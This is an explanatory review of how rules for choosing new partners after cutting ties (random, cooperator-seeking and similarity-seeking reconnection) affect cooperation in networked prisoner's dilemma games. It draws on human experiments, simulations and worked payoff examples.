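# How rules for choosing new partners affect cooperation in networked social dilemmas

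## What is a networked social dilemma, and what can an agent change about its ties?

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Fishing crews that share a stock face this problem, as do flatmates who share the cleaning. In a networked social dilemma, each agent has ties to a few others and plays only with them. If agents can also break ties and form new ones, which researchers call rewiring, they must decide whom to play with as well as whether to cooperate. An agent that has dropped a partner needs a rule for finding a new one. It can pick one at random, look for one with a record of cooperating, or look for one that resembles itself. Biologists, physicists, social scientists and computer scientists have studied how such rules affect cooperation, both in simulations and in experiments where people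 play for small sums of money.

### The game

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009), a review of models in which behaviour and network change together, gives the standard letters for the four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T (the temptation) for a player who defects against a cooperator, and S (the sucker's payoff) for that cooperator. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then does better by defecting whether the other player cooperates (because T > R) or defects (because P > S). But if both defect, each gets P, which is less than the R each would get if both cooperated.

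Its simplest form is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) used c = 50 and b = 100 in an online experiment with 1,529 people, which gives the following payoffs (row player's first).

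| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50, 50 | −50, 100 |
| **Defect** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Whichever column the partner picks, the row player is 50 units richer for defecting.

Some experiments use payoffs other than the donation game's, which changes what a player gains or loses by cutting a tie. In the donation game, two defectors earn nothing from each other, the same as if they had no tie. In Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, players earned 4 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 point each for mutual defection. When one player defected against a cooperator, the defector earned 7 points and the cooperator lost 1. With these payoffs, a defector gains from every tie, even one to another defector, and a cooperator loses little by keeping a tie to a defector.

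### Playing only with neighbours

A network consists of agents and the ties between them, and an agent's degree is the number of ties it has. In each round, an agent plays the game once along each tie and adds up the results. In the donation game, a cooperator with k ties, m of them to cooperators, earns mb − kc. A defector in the same position would earn mb. With the numbers above, a cooperator with four ties and three cooperating neighbours earns 100 units and a defector would earn 300, so the network has not removed the dilemma.

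Agents on a network do not all face the same mix of partners. In a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often, so defectors always earn more. But on a network, a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 200, while a defector with a single cooperating neighbour earns 100. Whether cooperators earn more than defectors therefore depends on who has ties to whom, and in particular on assortment, the extent to which cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do.

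In most models and experiments, an agent must take the same action towards all its neighbours in a given round. It cannot defect against a defector without also hurting its cooperating neighbours, so cutting the tie is the only response it can aim at a single neighbour. Some newer work lifts this restriction. In the simulations in *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025), an agent can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another in the same round.

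### How agents revise their behaviour

In the older models agents learn by imitation: they copy neighbours who earn more. A common version picks an agent y and one of its neighbours x at random, compares their payoffs Π, and has y take over x's behaviour with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(\Pi_y-\Pi_x)/K]}$$

where K measures noise. If x earned 200, y earned 100 and K is 50, then y copies x with a probability of about 88%. As K shrinks towards zero, y copies a better-paid neighbour every time and a worse-paid one never. A blunter version has each agent copy whichever neighbour earned most. Imitation is convenient to simulate and carries over easily to biology, where fitter individuals leave more offspring that behave as they did. As an account of people it is incomplete: Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*,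 cite experimental evidence that imitation explains about 62% of strategic choices and leaves up to 38% unexplained.

Under reinforcement learning an agent goes by its own rewards and need not know what anyone else earned. The most common method in this literature is Q-learning. The agent keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, usually takes the action with the highest score, and now and then tries one at random. After each round it updates the score of what it just did:

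$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\Pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')]$$

Here Π is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and γ sets how much the agent values later rewards. Weng and Lee give each agent a separate set of scores for every neighbour, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The situation is whether neither, one or both of the pair cooperated. Their agents can learn whether to rewire a tie in the same way, using a second set of scores for "rewire" and "do not rewire". These scores are based on the rewards accumulated from a neighbour since the last chance to rewire.

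### What goes into a rewiring step

The term "rewiring" covers several choices, and two studies of rewiring may have very few of them in common.

Studies differ in who can change a tie and when. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, the software randomly drew a fixed share of all pairs of players each round, then randomly picked one member of each pair to decide about the tie. Wang and colleagues let every player make up to a set number of changes after a set number of rounds. In Weng and Lee's model, only agents that cooperated while a neighbour defected can rewire, so the choice to leave belongs to the exploited side. The rewiring rate, which is how often agents get the chance to change ties, has large effects of its own.

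An agent also needs a rule for cutting ties. It might cut them with some fixed probability, cut only its ties to defectors, or learn from experience which ones to cut. Weng and Lee held the chance of cutting constant at 10% so that they could compare ways of finding new partners. In the human experiments, players decided for themselves whether to cut a tie, knowing what the other person had recently done.

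The reconnection rule determines how an agent gets its next partner, and it can be separated from the decision to leave the current one. *Cooperators Unite!* (Kun, Boza and Scheuring, 2010) compares several such rules. In one, an agent rejects a defecting partner and draws the replacement at random; in another, it turns to the partners of a partner it trusts. In experiments, partner selection is often partly random and partly chosen. Shirado and colleagues' players could not search for partners, since the software proposed the pairs, but a player who was offered a stranger saw that stranger's last action and could decline. Wang and colleagues criticised earlier experiments for offering only random partners, because people outside the laboratory can usually select among many. They let their own players approach anyone in the group of 24 and showed them everyone's choices for up to five previous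 rounds.

Finally, the rules differ in whose consent a tie requires. In both experiments, a player could cut a tie alone. Wang and colleagues required mutual consent to form one, so one player proposed and the other accepted or refused, and a refused proposal still used up a move. Shirado and colleagues let one player form a tie without the other's consent, so a defector could attach itself to a cooperator, who could not cut the tie until a later round happened to offer the chance. They chose this rule because players who must answer every proposal tend to run out of time and because most models assume one-sided choice, but they said that mutual consent would probably have changed their results. Defectors also gain from cooperating partners, so if they need nobody's permission, the freedom to seek out cooperators helps them at least as much as it helps anyone else.

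Strictly, "rewiring" means swapping one tie for another, so the number of ties in the network stays the same. The term applies only loosely to these two experiments, because players could add ties without dropping any. They did, and their networks grew denser as the game went on.

### The three reconnection rules

An agent using random reconnection picks its new partner by chance. A cooperator-seeking agent picks a partner with a record of cooperating or a reputation for it, and a similarity-seeking agent picks one that resembles itself in behaviour or in some visible trait. Weng and Lee compare all three rules. In their similarity rule, which is based on behaviour, an agent whose actions have been more than 50% cooperative looks for other cooperators, and any other agent looks for defectors.

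Take eight agents in a ring, A–B–C–D–E–F–G–H and back to A, so that each has a degree of two. Their records are as follows.

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past actions that were cooperative | 30% | 10% | 90% | 20% | 80% | 10% | 70% | 90% |

Suppose A has just cooperated with B, B defected, and A cuts the tie. A still has its tie to H, so the candidates are C, D, E, F and G. Of these, C, E and G count as cooperators because their records are above one half. If A chooses at random, with each candidate equally likely, it has a 60% chance of getting a cooperator. If A seeks cooperators, it chooses C, E or G. If A seeks similar agents, it chooses D or F, because A has mostly defected. In every case, A returns to two ties, B drops to one, and the new partner rises to three.

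Now suppose A has a record of 80%. It would choose C, E or G whether it sought similar partners or cooperators. When similarity means similar behaviour, the two rules differ only in which partners defectors choose. When it means a shared visible trait, records don't matter. If A, C and F speak the same language, for example, A picks C or F. A self-interested defector seems to have little reason to follow the similarity rule, since a tie to a cooperator would bring it 100 units a round and a tie to another defector would bring it nothing. Perc and Szolnoki raised a related concern well before Weng and Lee's simulations. They wrote that if a modeller makes cooperators link with cooperators and defectors with defectors, nobody should be surprised when cooperation does well.

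The rules also differ in the information an agent needs. It needs none to reconnect at random, but under the other two rules it needs some way to observe strangers before dealing with them.

### Why fixed networks were not enough

Researchers became interested in partner choice partly because they were disappointed by a simpler idea, that a fixed network could support cooperation. As Perc and Szolnoki recount, Nowak and May showed in 1992 that simulated cooperators on a fixed grid can protect themselves from defectors by forming clusters. Many simulations followed, and networks in which a few agents have very many ties looked especially promising for cooperation.

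People in experiments did not behave like the simulated players. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) put 625 people on a grid where everyone had four neighbours and another 604 on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both, along nearly identical curves. Players responded to what their neighbours had done but showed no visible response to what those neighbours had earned, so they were not copying successful neighbours, the behaviour that drives the simulations. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tried five network shapes with groups of 24 and found that the shape had no significant effect on how much people contributed.

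*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reports an exception. In theory, a fixed network favours cooperation only if b/c is larger than k, the number of neighbours, and the paper points out that most of the failed experiments had not met this condition. Its own experiments put players on rings with two, four or six neighbours and varied b/c over the same values. Cooperation held steady where b/c exceeded k and decayed elsewhere. The result seems solid for rings, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' grid met a generalised form of the condition and cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues attribute this decline to each network having been run only once and to the players being high-school students, which is possible but untested. Even if the condition is right, it is hard to meet. In the game tabled above, b/c is 2, so each agent in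 a fixed network would need fewer than two neighbours.

Fixed neighbours did not stabilize cooperation among language models either. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the conditions, and in the sparse ring GPT-4 cooperated less with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones.

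Fehl, van der Post and Semmann (2011), in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, found more cooperation when participants could break links than when they could not. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, reported that cooperation stayed high when people could update their ties often. Their participants both broke links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators, so we cannot tell from this result alone how much of the cooperation came from leaving bad partners and how much from choosing good ones.

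## Why does the choice of the next partner change whether cooperation pays?

Rewiring can make cooperation pay by giving cooperators better partners or more partners than defectors have. Which happens depends on the reconnection rule, on who may move, and on who may refuse.

### The assortment condition

Let $p_C$ be the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates and $p_D$ the chance that a defector's partner does. In the donation game, a cooperator pays c on every tie and receives b on a share $p_C$ of them, so it earns $bp_C - c$ per tie on average. A defector earns $bp_D$. Cooperators therefore earn more per tie when

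$$b\,(p_C - p_D) > c$$

The difference $p_C - p_D$ measures assortment. With b = 100 and c = 50, as in Shirado and colleagues' experiment, it has to exceed 0.5 for cooperators to earn more than defectors. If cooperators' partners cooperate 80% of the time, cooperators earn 30 units per tie. Defectors earn 20 units per tie if their partners cooperate 20% of the time, but 40 if their partners cooperate 40% of the time.

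Several researchers reached this condition by different routes. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* (Cohen, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1982 model by Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza in which a fraction m of individuals meet someone of their own type and the rest meet someone at random. Cooperation can evolve in that model if c < bm. This is the same condition because, if a share f of the population cooperates, $p_C = m + (1-m)f$ and $p_D = (1-m)f$, so the difference is m. Bergstrom, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, defined an "index of assortativity" for populations whose members always cooperate or always defect. Bergstrom's *Evolution of Social Behavior* (2002) connects the index to older ideas in biology. For pairs, the index equals the correlation the geneticist Sewall Wright used in 1921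 to describe how alike mates are. For full siblings who each take their behaviour from one parent at random, the index is one half, and the condition becomes Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost.

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, split each agent's payoff into what it gets from its own act and what it gets from the acts of others. In the donation game, a cooperator lowers its own payoff by c to give its partner a benefit b. If agents meet at random, both types receive the same help from others, so cooperators earn c less than defectors. If cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, cooperators earn more whenever b > c. Fletcher and Doebeli stress that it makes no difference whether help reaches cooperators through kinship, partner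 choice or some other route. Their condition gives the amount of assortment that cooperation needs, but a mechanism still has to produce it.

The condition takes this simple form only in the donation game. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a version for any payoffs T, R, P and S that also depends on the share of cooperators. With the payoffs that Wang and colleagues first used (7, 4, 1 and −1), the assortment needed rises from 0.4 when cooperators are rare to 0.5 when nearly everyone cooperates.

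### Counting ties under each rule

A small model illustrates how the three reconnection rules affect $p_C$, $p_D$ and the number of ties. It is not a published result.

In a model of a large network, a share f of the agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. Ties initially join agents at random. At each step, a random tie breaks, and one of its two agents, chosen at random, finds a new partner while the other loses the tie. Time t is the number of rewirings divided by the number of ties. By time t, a share $e^{-t}$ of the ties has never broken. At t = 1 this share is about 37%, because some ties have broken more than once.

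Under random reconnection, cooperators and defectors have the same probability f of getting a new partner who cooperates. Both $p_C$ and $p_D$ stay at f, so assortment stays at zero no matter how long rewiring continues.

Under similarity-seeking, every rewired tie joins two agents of the same type. Mixed ties, those between a cooperator and a defector, survive only if they have never broken, so their number shrinks as $e^{-t}$. When a mixed tie breaks, the cooperator and the defector are equally likely to be the one that finds a new partner, so on average neither type gains ties at the other's expense. This gives $p_C = 1-(1-f)e^{-t}$ and $p_D = fe^{-t}$, and assortment is

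$$p_C - p_D = 1 - e^{-t}$$

If everyone, including defectors, seeks cooperators, every new partner is a cooperator. When a defector's tie breaks, it has a one-half chance of being the one that looks for a new partner and so keeps the tie. Otherwise it loses the tie for good, because nobody picks defectors. Defectors' share of all tie ends therefore shrinks from 1 − f to $(1-f)e^{-t/2}$. Their remaining partners are as likely to be cooperators as the cooperators' own partners are, since both types seek cooperators, so assortment stays at zero.

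The following table gives the results at t = 1 when half the agents cooperate, agents start with four ties on average, b = 100 and c = 50.

| Rule, followed by everyone | Ties per cooperator | Ties per defector | $p_C$ | $p_D$ | Cooperator's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reconnection | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 200 |
| Similarity-seeking | 4 | 4 | 82% | 18% | 126 | 74 |
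| Cooperator-seeking | 5.6 | 2.4 | 70% | 70% | 110 | 169 |

With these payoffs, only similarity-seeking puts cooperators ahead. Under that rule they earn more than defectors when

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{1-e^{-t}}$$

which is about 1.6 at t = 1. Under cooperator-seeking, cooperators have $[1-(1-f)e^{-t/2}]/f$ times as many ties as at the start and defectors have $e^{-t/2}$ times as many. Multiplying these numbers by the earnings per tie shows that cooperators earn more in total when

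$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{1-e^{-t/2}}$$

or about 2.5 at t = 1. The share f drops out of both thresholds. Cooperator-seeking therefore needs exactly twice as many rewirings as similarity-seeking to reach the same threshold. For a game with b/c = 2, that means about 1.4 rewirings per tie instead of 0.7.

Cooperator-seeking produces higher average earnings, though. Each tie end that belongs to a cooperator adds b − c = 50 units to the network's total earnings. In the example, cooperators hold 70% of the tie ends under cooperator-seeking and 50% under the other two rules, so average earnings are 139 instead of 100. But compared with similarity-seeking, only defectors gain. They earn 169 instead of 74, while cooperators earn 110 instead of 126.

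### Better partners or more partners

When everyone seeks cooperators, any advantage cooperators have comes entirely from having more partners. If b rises from 100 to 150 in the example, cooperators earn more than defectors in total (304 units against 254) but still only about half as much per tie (55 against 105). Cooperation can then spread if agents copy neighbours with higher total earnings, but not if they copy neighbours with higher average earnings per tie, however large b is. Under similarity-seeking, both types have the same number of ties on average, so the two comparisons give the same result.

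The same issue arises in fixed networks. Kun and colleagues note that networks in which a few agents have very many ties are especially good for cooperation only if agents add up their payoffs over all their ties. If agents average them instead, these networks behave much like ones where everyone has the same number of ties. Perc and Szolnoki describe a popular imitation rule for networks of this kind. An agent y copies a better-paid neighbour x with probability

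$$W = \frac{\Pi_x-\Pi_y}{\Delta\, k_q}$$

where $k_q$ is the larger of the two agents' degrees and, in the prisoner's dilemma, Δ = T − S. Although the formula divides by a degree, it still compares totals, so an agent with many modestly paying ties can outdo one with a few lucrative ties.

A recent model shows that playing more can be enough to make cooperation pay, even without better partners. In Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, agents can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and the weight of a tie stands for how often two agents play. This weight quickly settles at the average of the two agents' levels of cooperation, so it is 1 between two full cooperators, ½ between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between two full defectors. If the population is half full cooperators and half full defectors, cooperators have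 three times as much tie weight as defectors. But the defectors play only with cooperators, while a third of the cooperators' play is with defectors. Assortment, as defined above, is therefore minus one third, although Russell and colleagues call the network assortative. Cooperators still earn more in total once b exceeds 3c, because they play so much more. This fits the paper's simulations, which start from evenly spread levels of cooperation. At about b = 3c, the fast-changing network begins to produce much more cooperation than a fixed network in which everyone has ties to everyone.

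Adding up an agent's payoffs across partners makes sense when an extra partner takes no time away from the others, as when a program trades with many others at once. Averaging them is more accurate when agents have a fixed amount of time to divide among their partners. In that case, a rule that only gives cooperators more partners does little for them.

### Who may move and who may refuse

So far, either agent in a broken tie could find a new partner, but in Weng and Lee's simulations only exploited cooperators can. For a cooperator, seeking cooperators and seeking agents like itself are the same rule, so each move under either targeted rule turns a mixed tie into a tie between cooperators. Under random reconnection, a move does this only with probability f, the fraction of agents who cooperate, and otherwise the cooperator swaps one defector for another. The targeted rules therefore remove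 mixed ties 1/f times as fast as random reconnection does. That is twice as fast when half the agents cooperate and ten times as fast when a tenth do, so the advantage of targeting is largest when cooperators are rare.

Random reconnection also eventually pairs cooperators with each other, because a cooperator that keeps leaving defectors will draw another cooperator and stay. Out-for-Tat relies on the same effect. Under this rule, a player stays with a partner only if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one.

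When only exploited cooperators move, cooperators get both better partners and more of them. In the same example, with f = 0.5 and four ties each at the start, cooperators have five ties on average once half of the mixed ties have gone, and 80% of their partners cooperate. Defectors have three, and a third of their partners cooperate. Cooperators then earn more per tie than defectors if b/c is above about 2.1, and more in total if it is above about 1.7. Reaching this point takes one rewiring for every four ties under the targeted rules and one for every two under random reconnection. Similarity-seeking by everyone needs nearly one rewiring per tie to bring the threshold for totals down to 1.7, because many of the moves replace ties that were already fine.

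Now suppose that defectors may also leave defecting partners, and that every agent leaves each of its defecting partners at the same rate and draws the replacement at random. Defectors' mix of partners then improves as fast as cooperators' does, and assortment stays at zero. Cooperators can gain only by having increasingly more partners than defectors. In Kun and colleagues' simulations, even that was impossible because the rules kept the distribution of ties constant. They found that dropping defectors and drawing new partners at random helped cooperation only if defectors could not do the same. More selective rules, such as letting the new partner choose which of its own partners to give up, helped even when defectors used them too.

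Consent matters at least as much. In a prisoner's dilemma, as Bergstrom points out, everyone would rather have a cooperator for a partner. Cooperators and defectors therefore sort because cooperators can turn defectors away, not because the two types want different partners. If people can tell the types apart and groups can restrict entry, cooperators admit only one another and defectors are left with each other.

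The tie-counting model gives the same result. Suppose everyone seeks cooperators, but cooperators refuse defectors, and a refused defector links to another defector instead. Every rewired tie then joins two agents of the same type, exactly as under similarity-seeking, and the threshold at t = 1 falls from 2.5 to 1.6. This largely answers the objection that a self-interested defector has no reason to seek out other defectors, because defectors can end up linked to each other simply because cooperators refuse them.

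People only sometimes use their right to refuse a partner. When players in Wang and colleagues' games could change ties after every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals, which reduced their earnings only slightly under the original payoffs. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose ties to other defectors as to cooperators. This fits the idea that they expected cooperators to refuse, but defectors also earned a little from ties with each other.

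Refusal also requires some way of telling the types apart. Bergstrom considers agents with visible but imperfect labels. Everyone prefers apparent cooperators, so apparent cooperators pair with each other, and apparent defectors are left to pair with each other. Suppose the labels are right for 80% of each type and half the population cooperates. A cooperator's partner cooperates 68% of the time and a defector's partner 32% of the time. Assortment is the difference, 0.36, so cooperation pays only if b/c exceeds about 2.8. As cooperation becomes nearly universal, assortment falls towards zero, because most agents labelled as defectors are mislabelled cooperators, and even a correctly labelled defector is usually paired with one of them. Bergstrom finds that such a population can settle into a stable mix of both types.

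Sobkowicz changes one assumption by letting cooperators know their own type, so even a cooperator mislabelled as a defector refuses an apparent defector and may go without a partner. With the same 80% accuracy, assortment then approaches 0.6 as cooperation becomes universal, and a population of only cooperators can be stable. Sobkowicz's payoff formula subtracts the cost c even for cooperators without a partner, who actually incur none, so if anything it understates how well cooperators do.

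### What fixed behaviour leaves out

The agents in the tie-counting model never change their behaviour, which makes the sums easy but leaves out a good deal.

A sorted network doesn't stay sorted if behaviour changes. When a cooperator whose partners all cooperate starts to defect, it keeps those partners at first, so all its ties become mixed ties between a defector and a cooperator. To keep the network sorted, rewiring has to replace mixed ties faster than new defections create them.

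Imitation also produces assortment, because neighbours who copy each other become alike. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) follows Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza in calling assortment "structural" when it comes from agents' surroundings, for example because like agents live close together, and "selective" when it comes from partner choice. Random reconnection does no harm in the tie-counting model, because there are no clusters of cooperators to break up. Where imitation has built such clusters, random reconnection breaks them up. Kun and colleagues cite earlier work in which this lowered a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors.

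The share of cooperators also changes, and the tie-counting model assumes that a seeker always finds the type it wants, however rare that type is. Izquierdo and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, an agent looks at a few random candidates and picks one of its own type if there is one. With three candidates, assortment is $1-(1-f)^3-f^3$, which is 0.75 when half the population cooperates but only 0.14 when 95% does, because the few defectors usually find only cooperators among their candidates. Full cooperation is therefore never stable in the prisoner's dilemma, however many candidates agents can look at, since a lone defector meets only cooperators and earns more than any of them. With enough candidates, though, a population with a large majority of cooperators can be stable. The model's payoffs count only the encounters that an agent itself initiates, so a defector loses nothing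 when nobody approaches it, whereas in a network it would lose ties.

If behaviour is fixed, agents also cannot respond to incentives. Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways partner choice might raise cooperation. Cooperators might find each other and avoid defectors, which is the sorting described above. They might also give defectors a reason to cooperate by refusing to partner with them. The assortment condition compares what the two types earn from their current partners, so it leaves out the second effect. An agent that expects to lose its partners by defecting may do better to cooperate even when assortment is zero.

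## How much does seeking cooperators add to random reconnection?

When agents can change their behaviour as well as their ties, cooperators benefit from moving ties away from defectors. But defectors usually earn more at the start, so others copy them. Cooperation depends on which process is faster. In simulations that compare ways of finding a new partner, agents who look for cooperators generally end up cooperating more than agents who draw at random. The size of the difference is uncertain because random draws already produce high cooperation in some models, and few comparisons change only how partners are chosen.

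### Reputation instead of chance

In *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008) give every agent a reputation. Perc and Szolnoki liken this to "image scoring", an earlier idea in which an agent's standing depends on how it has treated others. An agent sometimes imitates a partner and sometimes replaces one. To replace a partner, it drops the one with the lowest reputation and links either to whichever of its partners' partners has the highest reputation or to a random agent from the whole population.

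Agents tended to cooperate more when they more often chose new partners from among their partners' partners instead of at random. They had to change partners more often when defection was more tempting or the network was denser. Cooperation did much worse without reputations. Defectors followed the same search rule, so they could also drop their worst partner and link to a reliable cooperator. This meets Perc and Szolnoki's standard for such models, that defectors should be as skilful at choosing partners as cooperators.

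Still, neither comparison isolates the value of looking for a cooperator. The partner's partner with the best reputation is nearby as well as cooperative, while a random member of the population is usually neither. Linking to a partner's partner also closes a triangle, which may help cooperators cluster. Removing reputations changes more than the search for new partners, because agents also no longer know whom to drop.

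### Searching nearby or everywhere

*Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks* (Khoo, Fu and Pauls, 2016) comes closer to a clean test. Its agents live on a grid. In the main runs there are 400 of them, each starting with four permanent ties to immediate neighbours and eight ties that can change. An agent's reputation is the number of times it has cooperated so far.

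An agent that changes partners drops the lowest-reputation partner it is free to leave. It then links to the agent with the highest reputation within its search range with probability p, and otherwise to a random agent in that range. Raising p therefore shifts reconnection from random to cooperator-seeking without changing the dropping rule or the range. Cooperation generally rose with p in a test where the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 5 and agents rewired in one step out of five.

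In the main runs, where b/c was 10, cooperation could take hold even though p was only 0.1, meaning that agents chose nine out of ten new partners at random. These runs don't quite show the effect of random reconnection alone, because agents used reputations every time they decided whom to drop.

Whether cooperation lasted also depended on how far agents searched for partners. A local search was free but reached only three steps across the grid, which limited an agent to 24 possible partners. A global search reached everyone but cost 0.2, a fifth of what a tie between two cooperators pays each of them per round. When all agents searched locally, cooperation rose for a while and then gave way to defection. When all searched globally, cooperators attracted partners from across the population and became hubs, agents with far more ties than most, and cooperation lasted. Cooperators also came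 to dominate when agents started with a mix of search ranges and copied a partner's range along with its behaviour. Each of these three results comes from a single run, though Khoo and colleagues found similar results over a wide range of payoffs and rewiring rates.

Better information eventually made global search less attractive. Cooperators who searched globally were most common at p = 0.15. At p = 0.5, they dominated at first and drove out the defectors, but were then overtaken by cooperators who searched locally, who could find good partners nearby without giving up any payoff.

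Defectors could search under the same rules as cooperators. When rewiring was slow and cooperators had to give up a lot, globally searching defectors took over, because they could still find cooperators elsewhere after their own neighbourhoods had filled up with defectors. Even where cooperation won, the remaining defectors were often global searchers. Khoo and colleagues also tried a version in which the new partner had to agree. But partners agreed only if the proposer lay within their own search range, so cooperators still couldn't refuse a defector for defecting.

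### How far random draws get

Lee, Malik and Mucha (2018), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, reran a 2009 model by Fu, Wu and Wang in which all new partners are chosen at random. They used 1,000 agents with an average of ten ties each, and half of the agents started as cooperators. Each step picks a random tie between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, one of the two copies the other's strategy, and the agent copied is almost always the one that earns more. Otherwise, the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random agent it is not already tied to. The run ends when no ties between cooperators and defectors remain.

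In this version defectors never choose a partner, though a cooperator may pick a defector by chance. Cooperation could survive without anyone seeking out cooperators. It survived when fewer than about 40% of the steps were imitation at b/c = 5, and fewer than about 10% at b/c = 1.25. When cooperators did survive, the network usually split into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors with no ties between them.

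With b/c = 2, a targeted search could roughly halve the number of reconnections cooperators need to catch up with defectors. In this model, mutual cooperation gives each side 1, mutual defection gives each 0.5, and a defector gets 1.5 from a cooperator, who gets 0. At the start, about half of the 5,000 ties are mixed, and cooperators earn 5 on average while defectors earn 10. If nobody changed behaviour, cooperators would catch up once about 710 of the 2,500 mixed ties had become ties between cooperators. This takes about 1,430 random draws, because half the agents cooperate, but only 710 if cooperators can always find another cooperator. With behaviour fixed, both rules end with cooperators earning 15 and defectors 2.5, so targeting only saves time. That matters most when imitation is fast enough to eliminate cooperators before they catch up.

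Lee and colleagues also let defectors leave other defectors and draw new partners at random. When imitation was rare, slightly more agents ended up cooperating under this rule. A defector that leaves another defector for a cooperator creates a mixed tie, which the cooperator can then replace with a tie to someone else. After enough of these replacements, defectors had no ties left. When imitation was frequent, however, defectors took over before cooperators could build up their ties.

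In Kun and colleagues' simulations, giving defectors this freedom cancelled the benefit of random draws, but cooperators in them could not gain an advantage by having more ties.

Random draws can do even better. Perc and Szolnoki describe a 2004 model by Zimmermann and colleagues in which only ties between two defectors break, and the agent that leaves looks for a new partner at random. A 1% chance of searching was enough for almost everyone to cooperate, whatever the temptation to defect. The dilemma was mild, because an agent facing a defector earned no less by cooperating than by defecting. Agents copied their highest-earning neighbour, and later work on the model found that a few cooperators with extremely high payoffs sustained cooperation. A defector that randomly connected to one of them would copy it. Since almost everyone already cooperated, searching specifically for cooperators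 could hardly have raised cooperation further.

Agents can also find cooperators without knowing anyone's reputation. In a 2002 model by Ebel and Bornholdt, which Perc and Szolnoki also describe, an agent tries out a random new partner. If this raises its average payoff, it keeps the new partner and drops the one it does worst against. Defectors can do this too. Although the candidates are random, the ones agents keep tend to be cooperators, so random reconnection and cooperator-seeking are not entirely separate.

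In *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society* (Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi, 2008), agents also relied on experience. Each of the 1,000 agents kept a trust score for every partner, which changed with the payoffs it got from that partner and influenced which ties it dropped. After dropping a tie, an agent looked for a new partner, preferably among agents close to it in the network. Both cooperators and defectors could rewire. Cooperators formed tightly connected clusters and could survive in the prisoner's dilemma. But the model combined trust scores with local search, so the result can't be credited to the search alone.

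### How cooperators become hubs

Seeking cooperators tends to concentrate ties. If agents who can search the whole network all look for the partner with the best reputation, many of them choose the same one. Having more partners raises that agent's total payoff, which makes its neighbours more likely to copy it. Each neighbour that starts cooperating then raises the agent's payoff further.

In a donation game with b = 100 and c = 50, a cooperating hub with twelve partners, nine of whom cooperate, earns 300 units. One of its defecting partners has only two ties, both to cooperators, and earns 200. Under the imitation rule described earlier, with K = 50, this partner has a probability of about 88% of copying the hub when it compares their earnings. If it does, the hub's earnings rise to 400. A defector in the hub's position would earn 900 at first, but would lose 100 for every cooperating partner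 that copied it.

The models with reputations and random replacement give hubs especially high payoffs. Khoo et al. and Lee et al. both use payoffs equivalent to adding c to every payoff in the donation game and then dividing by b. This doesn't change who earns more on a fixed network where everyone has the same number of ties. But when the number of ties varies, players with more ties gain more, because the added amount is received on every tie. A cooperator no longer loses anything on a tie to a defector, and two defectors who are tied both receive a positive payoff.

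The bonus can reverse which group earns more. In the tie-counting example, when everyone sought cooperators, cooperators earned 110 units and defectors 169. With 50 units added per tie, cooperators earn 388 and defectors 290, even though no one has changed partners or behaviour. So these simulations probably overstate how much cooperators gain from popularity in situations where a bad partner lowers a person's payoff and a missing partner doesn't.

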